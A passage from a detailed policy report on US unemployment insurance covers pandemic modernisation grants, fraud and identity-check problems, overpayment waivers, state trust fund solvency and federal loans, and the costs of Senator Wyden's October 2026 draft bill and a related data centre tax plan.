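The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 provided $2 billion to prevent fraud, make unemployment benefits easier to claim and pay them on time. This funding was the main federal attempt to repair the system after the pandemic. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, Congress cancelled $1 billion of it that the Labor Department had not yet committed. About $783 million of the original $2 billion went to states as grants.

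In May 2025 the Labor Department ended all active grants. It told Congress they "no longer effectuate the Department's priorities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). The administration objected to spending on "equity", which here meant making benefits easier to claim. But Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025) reported that only 28 per cent of the grants, or $219 million, had gone to equity projects.

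Wisconsin lost $29 million in federal grants. According to the Wisconsin Examiner, this included $11.25 million for a new employer website and $6.3 million for anti-fraud work. Contractors had to stop before finishing. The state's governor, Evers (2026), wrote to President Trump in February 2026 that Wisconsin had been a national success story in detecting fraud when the administration ended its grants.

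Some of the completed work clearly helped claimants. The Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite* reports that states cut the time it takes to fill in an application by more than half and replaced hundreds of confusing letters. But there is little evidence of what the programme achieved overall. In August 2025 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access* criticised the department for failing to make states show that the $219 million had improved access. In April 2026 the inspector general's office began another audit, on whether states had used technology money to improve their systems (Nicolosi, *Audit of Unemployment Insurance Information Technology Modernization*, 2026).

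#### New systems and old ones

When GAO looked at eight states in early 2023, two had replaced their computer systems, one in 2018 and the other in 2021. The other six were still working to replace systems that were between 7 and about 50 years old. States that had moved to cloud computing, which lets an agency rent more capacity when demand rises, reported fewer breakdowns. Most of the eight said they lacked enough staff, or staff with the right skills, to manage the change, and all relied heavily on contractors.

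A new system can also make service worse at first. After Massachusetts launched a replacement in 2025, payments slowed, and by October the state was making only 49 per cent of first payments within 35 days. The rate had recovered to nearly 74 per cent by December, but News From The States reported that the state had never missed the 93 per cent standard by so much for so long in the past three decades. Massachusetts would have been less prepared for a surge in layoffs that autumn than it was before the replacement.

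A state can reduce this risk by replacing one part at a time, such as the application form or the page where claimants check their status. The Century Foundation says the Rescue Plan grants supported this approach, so that states would not have to spend tens of millions of dollars on a new system. Smaller projects are also easier to stop or correct. However, the state may still rely on the old program that calculates benefits, which is often the hardest part to change when Congress passes a new rule.

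Spending more on technology does not guarantee faster payments. Needels and colleagues found that states that devoted a larger share of their costs to technology did not consistently perform better. They found better performance in states that spent a larger share on work that does not depend on the number of claims, such as checking accuracy and monitoring performance.

No one has a complete national picture of which state systems could handle a surge in claims. In December 2024, the Labor Department published optional measures for states to test their systems, such as how long people take to complete a task online and how often errors occur. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported in June that the department had still not shown that it had assessed states' systems against those measures. GAO also found that the department had not completed all the strategies in its 2024 plan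 to transform UI. Department officials had said in April that they were reviewing their approach to ensure it matched the administration's priorities.

Claims processing has therefore improved unevenly. Many claimants have a better website than in 2020, and agencies have experience handling a crisis. But the largest fund for improvements is gone, annual grants still depend on workload, and several large states miss the payment standard even when few people are losing jobs.

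### What the October draft would do

In his response to GAO's reports on the pandemic, Wyden said his proposal with Bennet would fund technology and administration. But neither the Bennet office's summary of the 2025 bill nor the October draft's table of contents includes a title on technology or staffing.

The draft may still provide some administrative money. According to an unofficial summary of the 2025 bill on congress.wiki (2025), the federal government would pay the full administrative cost of certain benefits, including the emergency increase. That would protect state budgets, but the money would cover claims as states process them rather than preparation beforehand. Congress made the same promise for the temporary programmes in 2020, and it did not prevent the delays.

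Wyden has proposed administrative changes in separate bills. When he chaired the Finance Committee, he and its senior Republican, Mike Crapo of Idaho, published the *Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act*, which combined measures against fraud and overpayments with changes to make benefits easier to claim. The National Employment Law Project's *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework* welcomed its requirements for online claim systems and in-person alternatives. The proposal did not become law. Separate administrative bills may win Republican votes more easily, but Congress could then pass the new benefits without the means to deliver them.

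If that happened, the new benefits would run on the same computers and depend on the same staff as the old ones. Several of the changes would also give those staff more to do:

- **Reasons for quitting.** Whether a parent had a reasonable alternative to a closed nursery is a question for an adjudicator, and a longer list of accepted reasons would mean more such questions.
- **Recent wages.** Employers report wages after each quarter ends, so an agency that counts the latest quarter may have to ask the employer for figures or check the claimant's payslips.
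- **The ABC test.** Agencies would have to investigate more disputes about whether a worker was an employee.
- **The Jobseeker Allowance.** It would bring in people who have never dealt with the agency. If one in five of the unemployed people who now get no UI claimed the allowance, the number of people receiving benefits would rise by about half.

Other changes would save work. A uniform 26 weeks would replace formulas that give each claimant a different number, and a lower earnings threshold would reduce refusals and appeals over small amounts of missing pay. The draft would also abolish waiting weeks, so claimants in states such as North Carolina would receive benefits for their first week. The federal payment deadline would still fall on the same day, because the 21-day limit would replace the 14-day one.

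The best administrative argument for the draft is that it would put the rules in place before a crisis. In 2020 agencies had to write code for PUA in weeks and had no staff who knew the programme. If a permanent allowance had existed since 2015, agencies would already have had the forms, software and trained staff, and a surge would have meant more claims of a familiar kind. This advantage would be large, but only if states had time and money to build the new programme properly.

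Even if Congress passed the draft early in 2027, all 53 agencies would have less than a year to change their laws and reprogram their systems before the January 2028 deadline. They would also compete for the same contractors. An administrator told Needels and colleagues that this had happened with earlier federal grants, because only a few companies do the work and they could charge more when many states needed them at once. Congress could avoid some of this by paying for the new software in advance and staggering the deadlines, starting with the simplest changes, such as the higher maximum benefit.

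## Fraud, identity checks and overpayment demands

The agencies that kept genuine claimants waiting in 2020 also paid billions of dollars to criminals. When they tightened their checks, they cut off many people who were out of work. Later they asked others to repay benefits claimed in good faith.

Official figures on overpayments combine four different problems. The hospital clerk could run into any of them:

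| Problem | Example | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | A thief claims in the clerk's name while the clerk is still at work | Yes, by the thief |
| False statement | The clerk takes a part-time job and knowingly reports no earnings | Yes |
| Honest mistake | The clerk reports take-home pay instead of gross pay | No |
| Agency error | The agency counts one quarter's wages twice | No |

In the last three cases the clerk may have to repay the money. Fraud requires intent, and it usually brings penalties as well.

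### Why PUA was easy to rob

Employers' wage reports and replies help an agency spot false claims for regular benefits, but self-employed applicants have no employer to provide them. For most of 2020, PUA relied on applicants' own statements about their work, so a thief with a stolen name, birth date and Social Security number had most of what the form asked for. NELP's *ID Verification* reports that, according to Labor Department officials, crime rings used identities stolen in earlier data breaches, such as the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax.

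Applicants could also claim for weeks before they applied. This was fair to freelancers whose state had been slow to open PUA, but it meant that a new claim could pay a large sum at once. In a state that paid a minimum of $200 a week, a false claim filed in the second week of June 2020 and backdated to the end of March would have covered ten weeks, each with the $600 supplement, for a total of $8,000.

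States mostly checked claims against their own records. A shared database, the Integrity Data Hub, could show that someone had used one Social Security number in several states, but states did not have to use the database. In September 2022 the Labor Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) identified $45.6 billion in payments on suspicious claims. The largest share went to claims with Social Security numbers that appeared in more than one state. The rest involved suspicious email addresses, dead people and federal prisoners.

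The Department of Labor OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes how some of the thefts worked. A Nigerian man and his accomplices bought stolen details on criminal forums, opened US bank accounts to receive the benefits and converted the proceeds to Bitcoin. They sought about $10 million and got more than $1.5 million. A court ordered the man to repay 15 state agencies. In Michigan, staff at the state agency helped other thieves by removing fraud warnings from claims, in some cases for bribes, and the agency paid out more than $2.8 million on false claims.

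The December 2020 law closed some of these gaps after PUA had been running for about eight months. It limited backdating, required states to verify PUA applicants' identities and gave new applicants 21 days to produce evidence of their past work.

### How much thieves took

In September 2023, GAO estimated that fraud in all the UI programmes was likely between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of the benefits paid. This estimate replaced the figure of more than $60 billion that GAO (2023) had published in January. GAO had calculated the earlier figure by applying the low end of a fraud rate for regular UI to the pandemic programmes, and had warned about its limits.

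For the new estimate, GAO checked a sample of payments against other federal databases for signs of fraud and modelled how claims varied with economic conditions. The range reflects a 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

The Labor Department objected that GAO's estimate was probably too high. A database match can signal fraud but does not prove it. A small audit by the Department of Labor OIG (2026) covered 160 claimants in ten states whose claims looked fraudulent and who had received $684,475. The states confirmed only 20 per cent of that money as fraud. Some of the other 80 per cent may also have been fraudulent, because a state cannot confirm fraud that it has not investigated. GAO said it had used several data sources and extra checks to allow for this uncertainty, and that the full extent of the fraud would probably never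 be known.

Several other figures in circulation measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $191 billion | The inspector general's estimate of all improper payments, including mistakes |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO's estimate of fraud |
| $55.8 billion | Overpayments of every kind that states had identified by March 2023 |
| $5.3 billion | The part of those overpayments that states had classed as fraud |

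The inspector general reached the $191 billion figure by applying an improper payment rate of about 21.5 per cent to $888 billion in benefits. That rate includes agency errors and honest mistakes, but Bloomberg Tax's *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds* describes the entire $191 billion as money that could have been fraudulent.

### How much has come back

By March 2023, states had recovered $6.8 billion of the overpayments they had identified, including $1.2 billion of fraud. That $1.2 billion is about 1 per cent of GAO's estimate. In June 2025, the Labor Department returned about $4.4 billion in recovered fraud to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Tax. At a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2026), Representative LaHood cited the department's data in saying that 5 per cent of fraudulent payments had been recovered.

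Some banks wanted to return suspicious money in 2020 but could not find anyone to take it. A witness at the same hearing said that nobody had answered when the banks called. The banks also feared that a customer could sue them for freezing an account.

The inspector general's office examined 6.5 million prepaid card accounts at two of the four banks under review and found about $912 million that may have come from fraud. Unused cards still held $720 million of this, and the banks had passed the other $192 million to state unclaimed-property offices. The accounts held more than $1.3 billion in total, so states will have to separate stolen money from benefits that genuine claimants never collected.

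The deadline for bringing charges has also passed in many cases. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to charge fraud, and that limit began to expire for the earliest cases in March 2025. The House Ways and Means Committee's *House Passes Overwhelmingly Bipartisan Legislation to Empower Law Enforcement* (2025) records a House vote that month to extend the limit to ten years. According to the committee, the House later approved another bill by unanimous consent, which would also create a task force to recover money from prepaid cards. But the inspector general was still asking Congress for an extension in spring 2026. The limit for fraud committed in the programmes' final week expired in September 2026, and the Constitution bars Congress from reviving expired criminal cases.

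### When the checks hit genuine claimants

Some states responded to the thefts by temporarily stopping all benefits, according to NELP. Others froze large groups of claims. California stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims around the end of 2020. Its Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that the state's unemployment agency had confirmed more than half of them as legitimate. Those claimants had to prove their identity while their payments were stopped.

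Many states hired a private company, ID.me, to check identities online. NELP reports that ID.me won its first UI contract in June 2020, in Florida, and had contracts with at least 25 states a year later. Its usual check compares a photograph on an identity document with a video selfie. The check is quick for people with a recent smartphone, a good internet connection and a current driving licence, but much harder for people without these.

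Even people with documents could fail identity checks. According to NELP, checkers rejected one worker's birth certificate for having "too many folds to be real" and another's for being handwritten, although the second worker's state issued only handwritten certificates at the time. These individual cases, collected by a campaign group, do not show how often such mistakes happened.

Federal rules give claimants some protection. An agency that doubts a claimant's identity must notify them, let them respond and issue a written decision that they can appeal. Once payments have started, the agency may pause them only if evidence gives it a reasonable basis to suspect fraud. These rights help less when the agency takes months to review the claimant's response.

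Identity theft also harmed people who had never claimed benefits. Tens of thousands received tax forms in early 2021 for benefits that had gone to someone else. Victims who were later laid off could find that a claim already existed in their name.

### Bills for benefits already spent

In October 2020, states began telling some PUA recipients to repay money. NELP's account gives two main causes, and neither involved dishonesty.

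The first was the COVID-19 reason that every recipient needed to qualify for PUA. Several states had asked for it only on the first application. That autumn the Labor Department told these states that they needed a reason for every week, so they asked people who had already received PUA about the whole year. Anyone who did not reply counted as overpaid, even if the request had never reached them. Someone who had received $800 a week for 16 weeks could owe $12,800.

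The second was a mistake about PUA's minimum payment. PUA borrowed many rules from an older programme for disaster victims, whose minimum changes every quarter. Some states updated PUA's minimum in the same way instead of keeping the original amount. Even a small weekly difference created a debt.

#### Who could get a waiver

A waiver cancels the agency's right to collect an overpayment. In the pandemic programmes, a state could grant one if the claimant was not at fault and repayment would be "contrary to equity and good conscience", for example because it would cause serious hardship. The CARES Act allowed waivers for PEUC and the $600 supplement but not for PUA. Congress extended them to PUA in December 2020, after the first repayment notices had gone out. States may not waive fraud debts.

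Deciding each case separately would have taken a lot of staff time. In May 2021 the department therefore let states cancel whole groups of PUA debts at once, but only if the debts came from the mistake about the minimum or from a state calculating benefits from net instead of gross income. In February 2022 it allowed group waivers in more situations, including some in which a state had paid PUA although the claimant had said that none of the listed COVID-19 reasons applied. States could choose whether to use these waivers, so people with the same debt could be treated differently in different states.

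The Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2025), an audit of waivers, found that some states had improperly waived recovery of millions of dollars in overpayments, including fraudulent payments. It recommended stronger approval processes.

It is hard to say what happened to the debts overall. According to AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Data Continue to Amaze*, states recovered an average of 9 per cent of the overpayments they identified, with 18 per cent in California and 2 per cent in Colorado. California identified unusually few overpayments for its size, so its higher rate did not mean it had recovered much. Some of the data cannot be right. Vermont reported recovering three times as much in PUA overpayments as it had identified, and Hawaii reported waiving more than it had identified. New Jersey filed no overpayment report for two programmes that had paid out more than $20 billion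 there.

### Today's checks and their error rates

States now have better tools for checking claims than they did in 2020. They can compare claims with the National Directory of New Hires, which shows whether a claimant has started a job, and with prison and death records. The Labor Department tells states to use the directory, but the Congressional Research Service noted in February 2025 that no statute requires them to.

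Many states use Login.gov, a federal service, for identity checks. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 10-26* (2026) announced a version that examines identity documents more thoroughly. Twenty-two states and territories were using the earlier version in March, and another 25 had until the end of September to join. The department pays the cost of each check for at least two years.

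Claimants can finish the identity check at a post office, but they now have to start it online. States must therefore offer a separate way to prove identity without a computer.

Stricter document checks address a weakness in comparing a selfie with a driving licence, which cannot stop a thief whose own face is on both. In one scheme that began in August 2020, thieves made licences with their victims' details and their own photos, then used them to get claims through ID.me's identity verification. They filed at least 357 false applications in California and stole at least $4.8 million.

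State investigators provide the main measure of accuracy by re-examining a sample of paid claims. According to the Congressional Research Service, the estimated improper payment rate was above 10 per cent in 14 of the 18 years before its report. *Unemployment Insurance Is Rife With Fraud and Abuse* (2026), from the conservative advocacy group FGA, reports that more than a third of states had overpayment rates above 10 per cent in 2019, before the pandemic, and that one state made a third of its payments improperly.

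These figures are a good reason to worry about accuracy, but they are not fraud rates. They can include errors that identity checks would not prevent, such as a payment to a laid-off worker who looked for jobs but did not keep the required records, or to one whose former employer reported the wrong reason for the job loss.

Much less is known about genuine claimants whom the identity checks reject. The Labor Department used to require participating states to send it data on individual checks, but it dropped that requirement in April 2025, which will probably make wrongful rejections harder to count.

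From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of fraud without any review by staff. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93 per cent were wrong. By then it had already taken wages and tax refunds from many of the people accused.

Viviani (2026), in *Trump administration warns governors to crack down on unemployment insurance*, reported in June that the federal government was threatening to withhold money from states that did not do more against fraud, waste and abuse. A state has a reason to deny doubtful claims if it fears losing money for paying ineligible people but not for denying eligible claimants.

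### The 2024 Wyden-Crapo bill

Wyden has supported a more balanced approach. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024) describes the bill he introduced that July with Mike Crapo and ten other senators, five from each party. It would have:

- required states to compare claims with the new-hires directory, prison records and a shared system for spotting suspicious claims;
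- required electronic exchange of claim information between states and employers;
- extended the time limit for pandemic UI fraud cases from five years to ten;
- let states waive more pandemic debts where there was no fraud, and required them to drop any such overpayment that they had not established by the end of 2025;
- set standards for online claim systems and in-person alternatives.

The bill would also have let states keep 5 per cent of the ordinary overpayments they recovered, and up to 25 per cent of the money they recovered from pandemic fraud, to spend on administration. This would have given them a reason to pursue stolen money, most of which otherwise goes back to the federal government. But it could also have encouraged them to call mistakes fraud. If a state recovered a $10,000 pandemic debt, it would have kept $500 for a mistake and up to $2,500 for fraud.

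The National Employment Law Project welcomed the protection for people facing demands to repay "long-spent benefits", though it had concerns about other parts of the plan. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

None of the section headings in the October 2026 draft mentions fraud, identity checks or overpayments. The section on the Jobseeker Allowance may have its own rules on proof and repayment, but the draft has no general equivalent of the 2024 bill. This omission is strange because Wyden has called the pandemic system "vulnerable to fraud".

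The draft would indirectly prevent a few overpayments by requiring states to ignore more part-time earnings. For example, someone with a $450 benefit who forgot to report $100 of earnings would no longer be overpaid.

### Would the Jobseeker Allowance repeat PUA's losses?

Opponents of the Jobseeker Allowance can argue that it would recreate PUA's main weakness by paying people whose work no employer can confirm. The Labor Department estimated that 35.9 per cent of PUA payments were improper. If a million people received the allowance for the full 26 weeks, payments would total $6.5 billion. About $2.3 billion of that would be improper at PUA's rate, and $650 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

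The funding could make fraud worse. Employers pay for regular benefits, so they have a reason to complain about fraud in them. With the allowance, as with PUA, the money a state lost to fraud would be mostly federal.

Supporters can reply that PUA was unusually easy to exploit. States built it in a rush, many did not check identities at first, and the $600 supplement made each false claim far more valuable. A permanent programme could use checks that states had already tested. A false claim for the allowance would pay $250 a week, and a ban on backdating would prevent large first payments.

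Applicants for the allowance would also have to prove less about their past. Unlike PUA, the basic allowance does not depend on a lost job or job offer, so an agency would mainly have to check identity, age, income and whether the applicant was working.

Tax records would help with some of this. A freelance illustrator's 2025 return would show the illustrator's self-employment income, which matters for the supplement in a downturn, but not whether the work had stopped in November 2026. Federal privacy law also restricts access to tax returns, so agencies would need the claimant's consent or new authority from Congress.

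The new graduate might never have filed a tax return. An agency could still check the graduate's identity and confirm that no employer had reported wages, but it could not easily detect cash work or new freelance income. Hiding such income is harder to organise on a large scale than identity theft, because each false claim needs a real person willing to make it.

Neither side has enough evidence to settle the question. Opponents have not shown how much of PUA's loss came from the lack of employer records rather than from the rush, the backdating and the missing identity checks. Employer records did not stop all fraud in regular benefits either, as thieves claimed in the names of people who were still working. Supporters have not shown that today's checks could keep losses low in a programme without such records, or how many genuine applicants those checks would turn away.

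Congress could test this by starting the allowance in a few states. Investigators there could re-examine a random sample of payments and refusals, and Congress could set limits for wrong payments and wrong refusals before extending the programme nationwide.

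## Who pays: state trust funds, federal loans and new taxes

Employers pay for regular benefits through state payroll taxes, which also cover the agencies' mistakes and much of the money lost to fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* projects that states will collect $44.6 billion in fiscal year 2026 and pay $40.9 billion in regular benefits. The difference goes into the state trust funds, which are supposed to grow in good years and shrink in recessions.

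### How a layoff raises an employer's tax

Each employer has its own state tax rate, which rises when its former workers claim benefits, a system called experience rating. If the hospital clerk collects $500 a week for 20 weeks, the state adds $10,000 to the hospital's record, which it uses to set the hospital's rate in later years. (Government bodies and charities can instead repay the state for the benefits their former workers receive.) Federal law encourages experience rating. An employer with few layoffs might pay the state only 1 per cent, but it still gets the full 5.4-point federal credit if the state bases its lower rates on employers' records.

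The rate applies only to the first part of each worker's pay, known as the taxable wage base, which is $14,000 in Wisconsin. More than half of the state's employers paid less than 2 per cent in 2025, according to WWIS Radio's *WI unemployment insurance trust fund offered lower rates in 2025* (2026), so they paid less than $280 for a full-time worker.

The taxable wage base is $7,000 in California, $30,600 in Colorado and more than $70,000 in Washington. To raise $300 per full-time worker, California would need a tax rate of about 4.3 per cent, while Washington would need less than 0.5 per cent. With a $7,000 base, an employer pays the same tax for a part-time cashier earning $7,000 a year as for a software developer earning $130,000, although the developer could claim far more in benefits.

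Some states automatically raise their taxable wage base as wages grow. *Back to the base-ics* (Raderman, 2026), a study for the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, found that those states taxed a steady share of total wages over 25 years, while the share shrank badly in other states. The other states charged higher rates but still raised less relative to the size of their economies.

Experience rating gives employers a reason to avoid layoffs, but also a reason to contest claims. It works poorly when a company replaces most of its staff. Suppose a call-centre company has 600 workers, a $14,000 wage base and a 2 per cent rate, so it pays $168,000 a year. It replaces 500 workers with AI, and its rate jumps to 10 per cent. It now pays $140,000 a year for the 100 who remain, less than before. If the other 500 each collect $400 a week for 20 weeks, their benefits cost $4 million, and other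 employers in the state have to cover most of it. A company that uses AI to avoid hiring, without laying anyone off, pays nothing extra.

### The federal tax and the $378 threat

The federal tax (FUTA) is smaller than the state taxes and pays for grants to run the state agencies, the federal half of Extended Benefits (EB), and loans to states whose trust funds run out. Employers normally pay $42 a year per worker after a $378 credit. The tax applies to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, a limit Congress last raised in 1983. If the limit had kept up with prices, it would now be about $23,000.

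Employers lose the whole credit if their state's law breaks the federal conditions, but only part of it if their state is slow to repay a federal loan.

| Situation | Federal tax rate | Tax per worker |
|---|---|---|
| State in good standing | 0.6% | $42 |
| California, 2025 | 1.8% | $126 |
| US Virgin Islands, 2025 | 5.1% | $357 |
| State law breaks the federal conditions | 6.0% | $420 |

Wyden's draft would enforce its minimum benefits by denying the whole federal unemployment tax credit to employers in states that don't meet them. The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance Improvement Act Section-by-Section Summary* describes a separate bill that would use the same method to require 26 weeks of benefits. In a state with 3 million private-sector workers, losing the credit would cost employers about $1.1 billion a year.

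Whether the threat of losing the credit is enough to make a state comply depends on what complying would cost. Nationally, regular benefits cost about $263 a year per covered worker. If the draft raised them by half, employers would pay about $132 more per worker, well below the $378 they would lose if the state refused. The gap would be narrower in a state with very low benefits. In a year like 2020, when regular benefits cost about $900 per covered worker, raising them by half would cost more than the credit is worth. But no legislature could plan on a year like 2020, and a state that refused would also put its administrative grants at risk.

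The penalty is also too large for small violations, because the department can hardly raise every employer's tax over one badly drafted rule. In lesser disputes, the department can threaten the grants alone. CapRadio's *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026) reports that it did this in June 2026 over fraud.

### The pandemic loans

More than 20 states borrowed from the federal government after their trust funds ran out during the pandemic. The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) puts their total borrowing since January 2020 at $111.5 billion. The most they owed at any one time was $54.7 billion, at the end of April 2021. Total borrowing is much higher because states often repay part of a loan when taxes come in and borrow again when benefits are due.

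Many states used federal relief money from the CARES Act and the American Rescue Plan Act to repay these loans or avoid borrowing more. Texas put about $7 billion of Rescue Plan money into its trust fund, and Ohio used about $1.5 billion. This spared employers years of higher taxes. It also shifted part of a cost that employers normally pay to federal taxpayers, and helped states that had saved too little to cover their shortfalls.

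States that kept their loans had to repay them on a fixed timetable. Under the same rules, a state that borrows in June 2028 has until 10 November 2030 to repay. If it misses that date, its employers lose 0.3 points of their credit for 2030, or $21 a worker, and another 0.3 points for each further year the loan is unpaid. The extra tax goes towards the state's debt.

Employers in Connecticut and Illinois lost part of their federal unemployment tax credit only for 2022 (IRS, 2026). Employers in New York lost part of it for three years, which cost them $126 a worker in total, and they also paid a state surcharge to cover the loan's interest. New York still owed almost $6 billion in November 2024 (EY, 2024), but *California, Virgin Islands Face FUTA Credit Reduction for 2025* (PayrollOrg, 2025) reports that both New York and Connecticut repaid their loans before the 2025 deadline. New York did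 so as part of a budget deal that also raised its maximum benefit. The state had frozen that maximum while it was in debt, so unemployed workers also bore some of the loan's cost.

Two programmes still owed $21.4 billion on 1 January 2026. The US Virgin Islands owed about $20 million of that, and California owed the rest, or $1,461 for every covered worker in the state. California's trust fund held $20 million, and the state owed $628 million in interest for fiscal year 2025.

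Low unemployment has not solved California's problem, because its taxes do not cover its benefits even in good years. The Labor Department's projections for all states, which mostly reflect California, have states borrowing another $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2026 and repaying $2.7 billion themselves. The debt falls only because the extra federal tax from employers' lost credits pays off a further $1.8 billion. States would still owe $9.6 billion in September 2031, assuming unemployment averages just 3.7 per cent from 2027 onwards.

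California's employers could face a much higher charge. Once a state has been in debt for several years, federal law adds a surcharge if the state's taxes are low compared with its benefit costs. Coniglio (2026), in *California and Virgin Islands May Face Credit Reduction for 2026*, puts California's possible loss of credit for 2026 at 1.5 points without the surcharge, which would mean a federal tax of $147 a worker, and 5.3 points with it, which would mean $413. The Labor Department waived the surcharge for 2025, according to EY (2025), and Equifax's *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026* (2026) notes that such waivers have been usual. But a waiver does not reduce the debt, and Malara, writing for a staffing industry association in *California Employers Avoid Benefit Cost Rate Offset…For Now*, found it hard to see how the state could repay soon.

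Massachusetts sold $2.7 billion of bonds after the pandemic, of which about $1.9 billion was outstanding in January 2026. In 2025 it also agreed to repay the federal government $2 billion of emergency money that it had overdrawn. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Now is the Time* (2026) warns that the state's system still pays out more than it takes in.

### How ready the trust funds are

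At the end of 2025, the state trust funds held a combined $75.3 billion. California cannot spend Texas's reserves, so the Labor Department assesses each fund separately, comparing it with what that state paid in past recessions.

The average high cost multiple is one ratio divided by another. The first is the state trust fund's balance divided by the total wages paid in the state over a year. The second is benefits as a share of wages, averaged over the three years out of the last twenty in which that share was highest. At a multiple of 1.0, the recommended minimum, a state could pay a full year of benefits at the level of an average recession without any new tax revenue.

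Colorado's fund, for example, equals 0.55 per cent of wages, while benefits in its three worst years averaged 1.36 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a multiple of 0.40, so the fund could pay benefits at that rate for about five months. Alaska's multiple is 2.45.

| Multiple on 1 January 2026 | Number of programmes |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 23 |
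| 1.0 to 1.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 or more | 8 |

Of the 53 programmes, 18 meet the recommended level. In early 2020, 31 met it, and states still had to borrow tens of billions of dollars within months. States are now in a weaker position, even after several years without a recession.

Federal law does not require states to meet the standard or keep any particular balance, but states that meet it can qualify for short interest-free loans. States that don't tax employers enough to build up savings when unemployment is low, and the need is least obvious, have to raise taxes later, often when businesses are struggling. Washington's fund would have covered 6.7 months of benefits at the end of September, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Forecast* (2026), which is low enough to trigger an extra tax on employers in 2027. In *Unemployment Fund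 Crisis Worsens (Again)* (2025), the small-business lobby NFIB warned employers in another state that the state's fund would run out by the end of 2027, which would move them to a higher schedule of tax rates.

### What the bill would cost, and whom

The Senate Finance Committee published no cost estimate with the October draft. The draft's costs would fall on two groups. The split described below is based on the 2025 bill, and a section heading in the October draft confirms that the federal government would fully fund Extended Benefits (EB).

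| Part of the bill | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | Federal government (now half federal, half state) |
| Jobseeker Allowance | Federal government |
| $25 a week for each dependant | Federal government |
| Increase to 100 per cent of pay in declared emergencies | Federal government |
| At least 26 weeks of regular benefits | State trust funds |
| 75 per cent replacement rate and higher maximums | State trust funds |
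| Wider eligibility and no waiting week | State trust funds |

#### The federal share

If 7 million people were unemployed and 28 per cent of them received UI, about 5 million would not. By a rough estimate, the Jobseeker Allowance would cost about $13 billion a year if one in five of those 5 million drew it at any given time, and about $33 billion if half did. The higher figure is not far below what all the states now spend on regular benefits. The dependants' payments would cost much less, about $1.3 billion a year, assuming 2 million people on benefits and one dependant for every two of them.

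EB costs almost nothing now because it is not active in any state, but it could cost a great deal in a recession. PEUC, which also added weeks of benefits, cost $79 billion in fiscal year 2021 alone. The federal account that pays for EB receives only about $1.5 billion a year from the FUTA tax and still owed the Treasury $6 billion in September 2025. Unless Congress raised that tax, the Treasury would have to lend or give the account most of the money from general revenue.

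#### The states' share

If the 75 per cent replacement rate raised total regular benefits by half, states would need about $20 billion more a year, on top of the $44.6 billion they now collect. The increase could be larger, because the draft would also let more people claim for longer, or smaller, because some states already replace more than half of pay and the maximum would still limit what high earners get. Mississippi, whose maximum would more than double, would face a far larger increase than Washington State.

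Existing reserves would also run out sooner. A fund that can now pay a year of recession benefits could pay only eight months if those benefits were 50% larger. To meet the Labor Department's recommendation, a state would then need a multiple of 1.5 under the current measure, and only eight programmes have that.

The federal takeover of EB would give states some relief. At the highest level in the 2025 bill, the federal government would pay for 52 of a claimant's 78 weeks of benefits. But the relief would come in recessions, while the higher regular benefits would cost employers money every year.

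The draft's table of contents lists no section on the taxable wage base, and neither does the summary of the 2025 bill from Senator Bennet's office. This is a serious gap because the draft would raise the maximum benefit, which mainly helps people on middle and high wages, while still letting states tax only the first $7,000 of those wages. A state could raise its own base, but it could instead raise rates on the first $7,000, which would burden employers of part-time and low-paid workers most. Congress could prevent that by raising the FUTA base, because a state whose base is lower than the federal one puts part of its employers' federal tax credit at risk. With a $23,000 base and the current 0.6 per cent rate, FUTA would cost employers $138 a worker instead of $42.

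Edwards would go further and create a national system in which employers and employees share the tax, as they do for Social Security. She argues that workers who paid in would be more likely to know they could claim. Her plan would also cover people who are not on a payroll, which would bring in more revenue. Wyden's ABC test would widen the tax base slightly, since reclassified contractors would become taxable employees, but the clients of a genuinely independent freelancer would pay nothing towards the freelancer's Jobseeker Allowance.

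### The data centre tax package

Wyden's separate tax plan targets data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The details below come mainly from an August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), and the October text may differ.

The plan would introduce an excise tax and remove a set of tax breaks. The excise tax would take a low single-digit percentage of data centre operators' revenue from customers, before they deduct any costs. It would exempt internet infrastructure, small company IT departments, and small local operators that do not sell to the largest technology companies. For most operators, the tax would also be reduced in proportion to the value of their equipment from before 2024. For example, a centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025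 would pay a fifth less.

The largest companies could easily avoid a tax on receipts, because many of them use their own data centres without billing themselves. The white paper therefore proposes a minimum taxable amount, equal to part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, plus the year's spending on rent, wages and electricity, plus a normal profit for the industry. The company would pay tax on that amount or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. This rule might apply, for example, to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. Operators of data centres in space would owe the tax on services to American customers.

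The package would also end several tax breaks for data centres:

- **Bonus depreciation**, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it starts using it;
- **Opportunity zone benefits**, which reduce taxes on investments in designated low-income areas;
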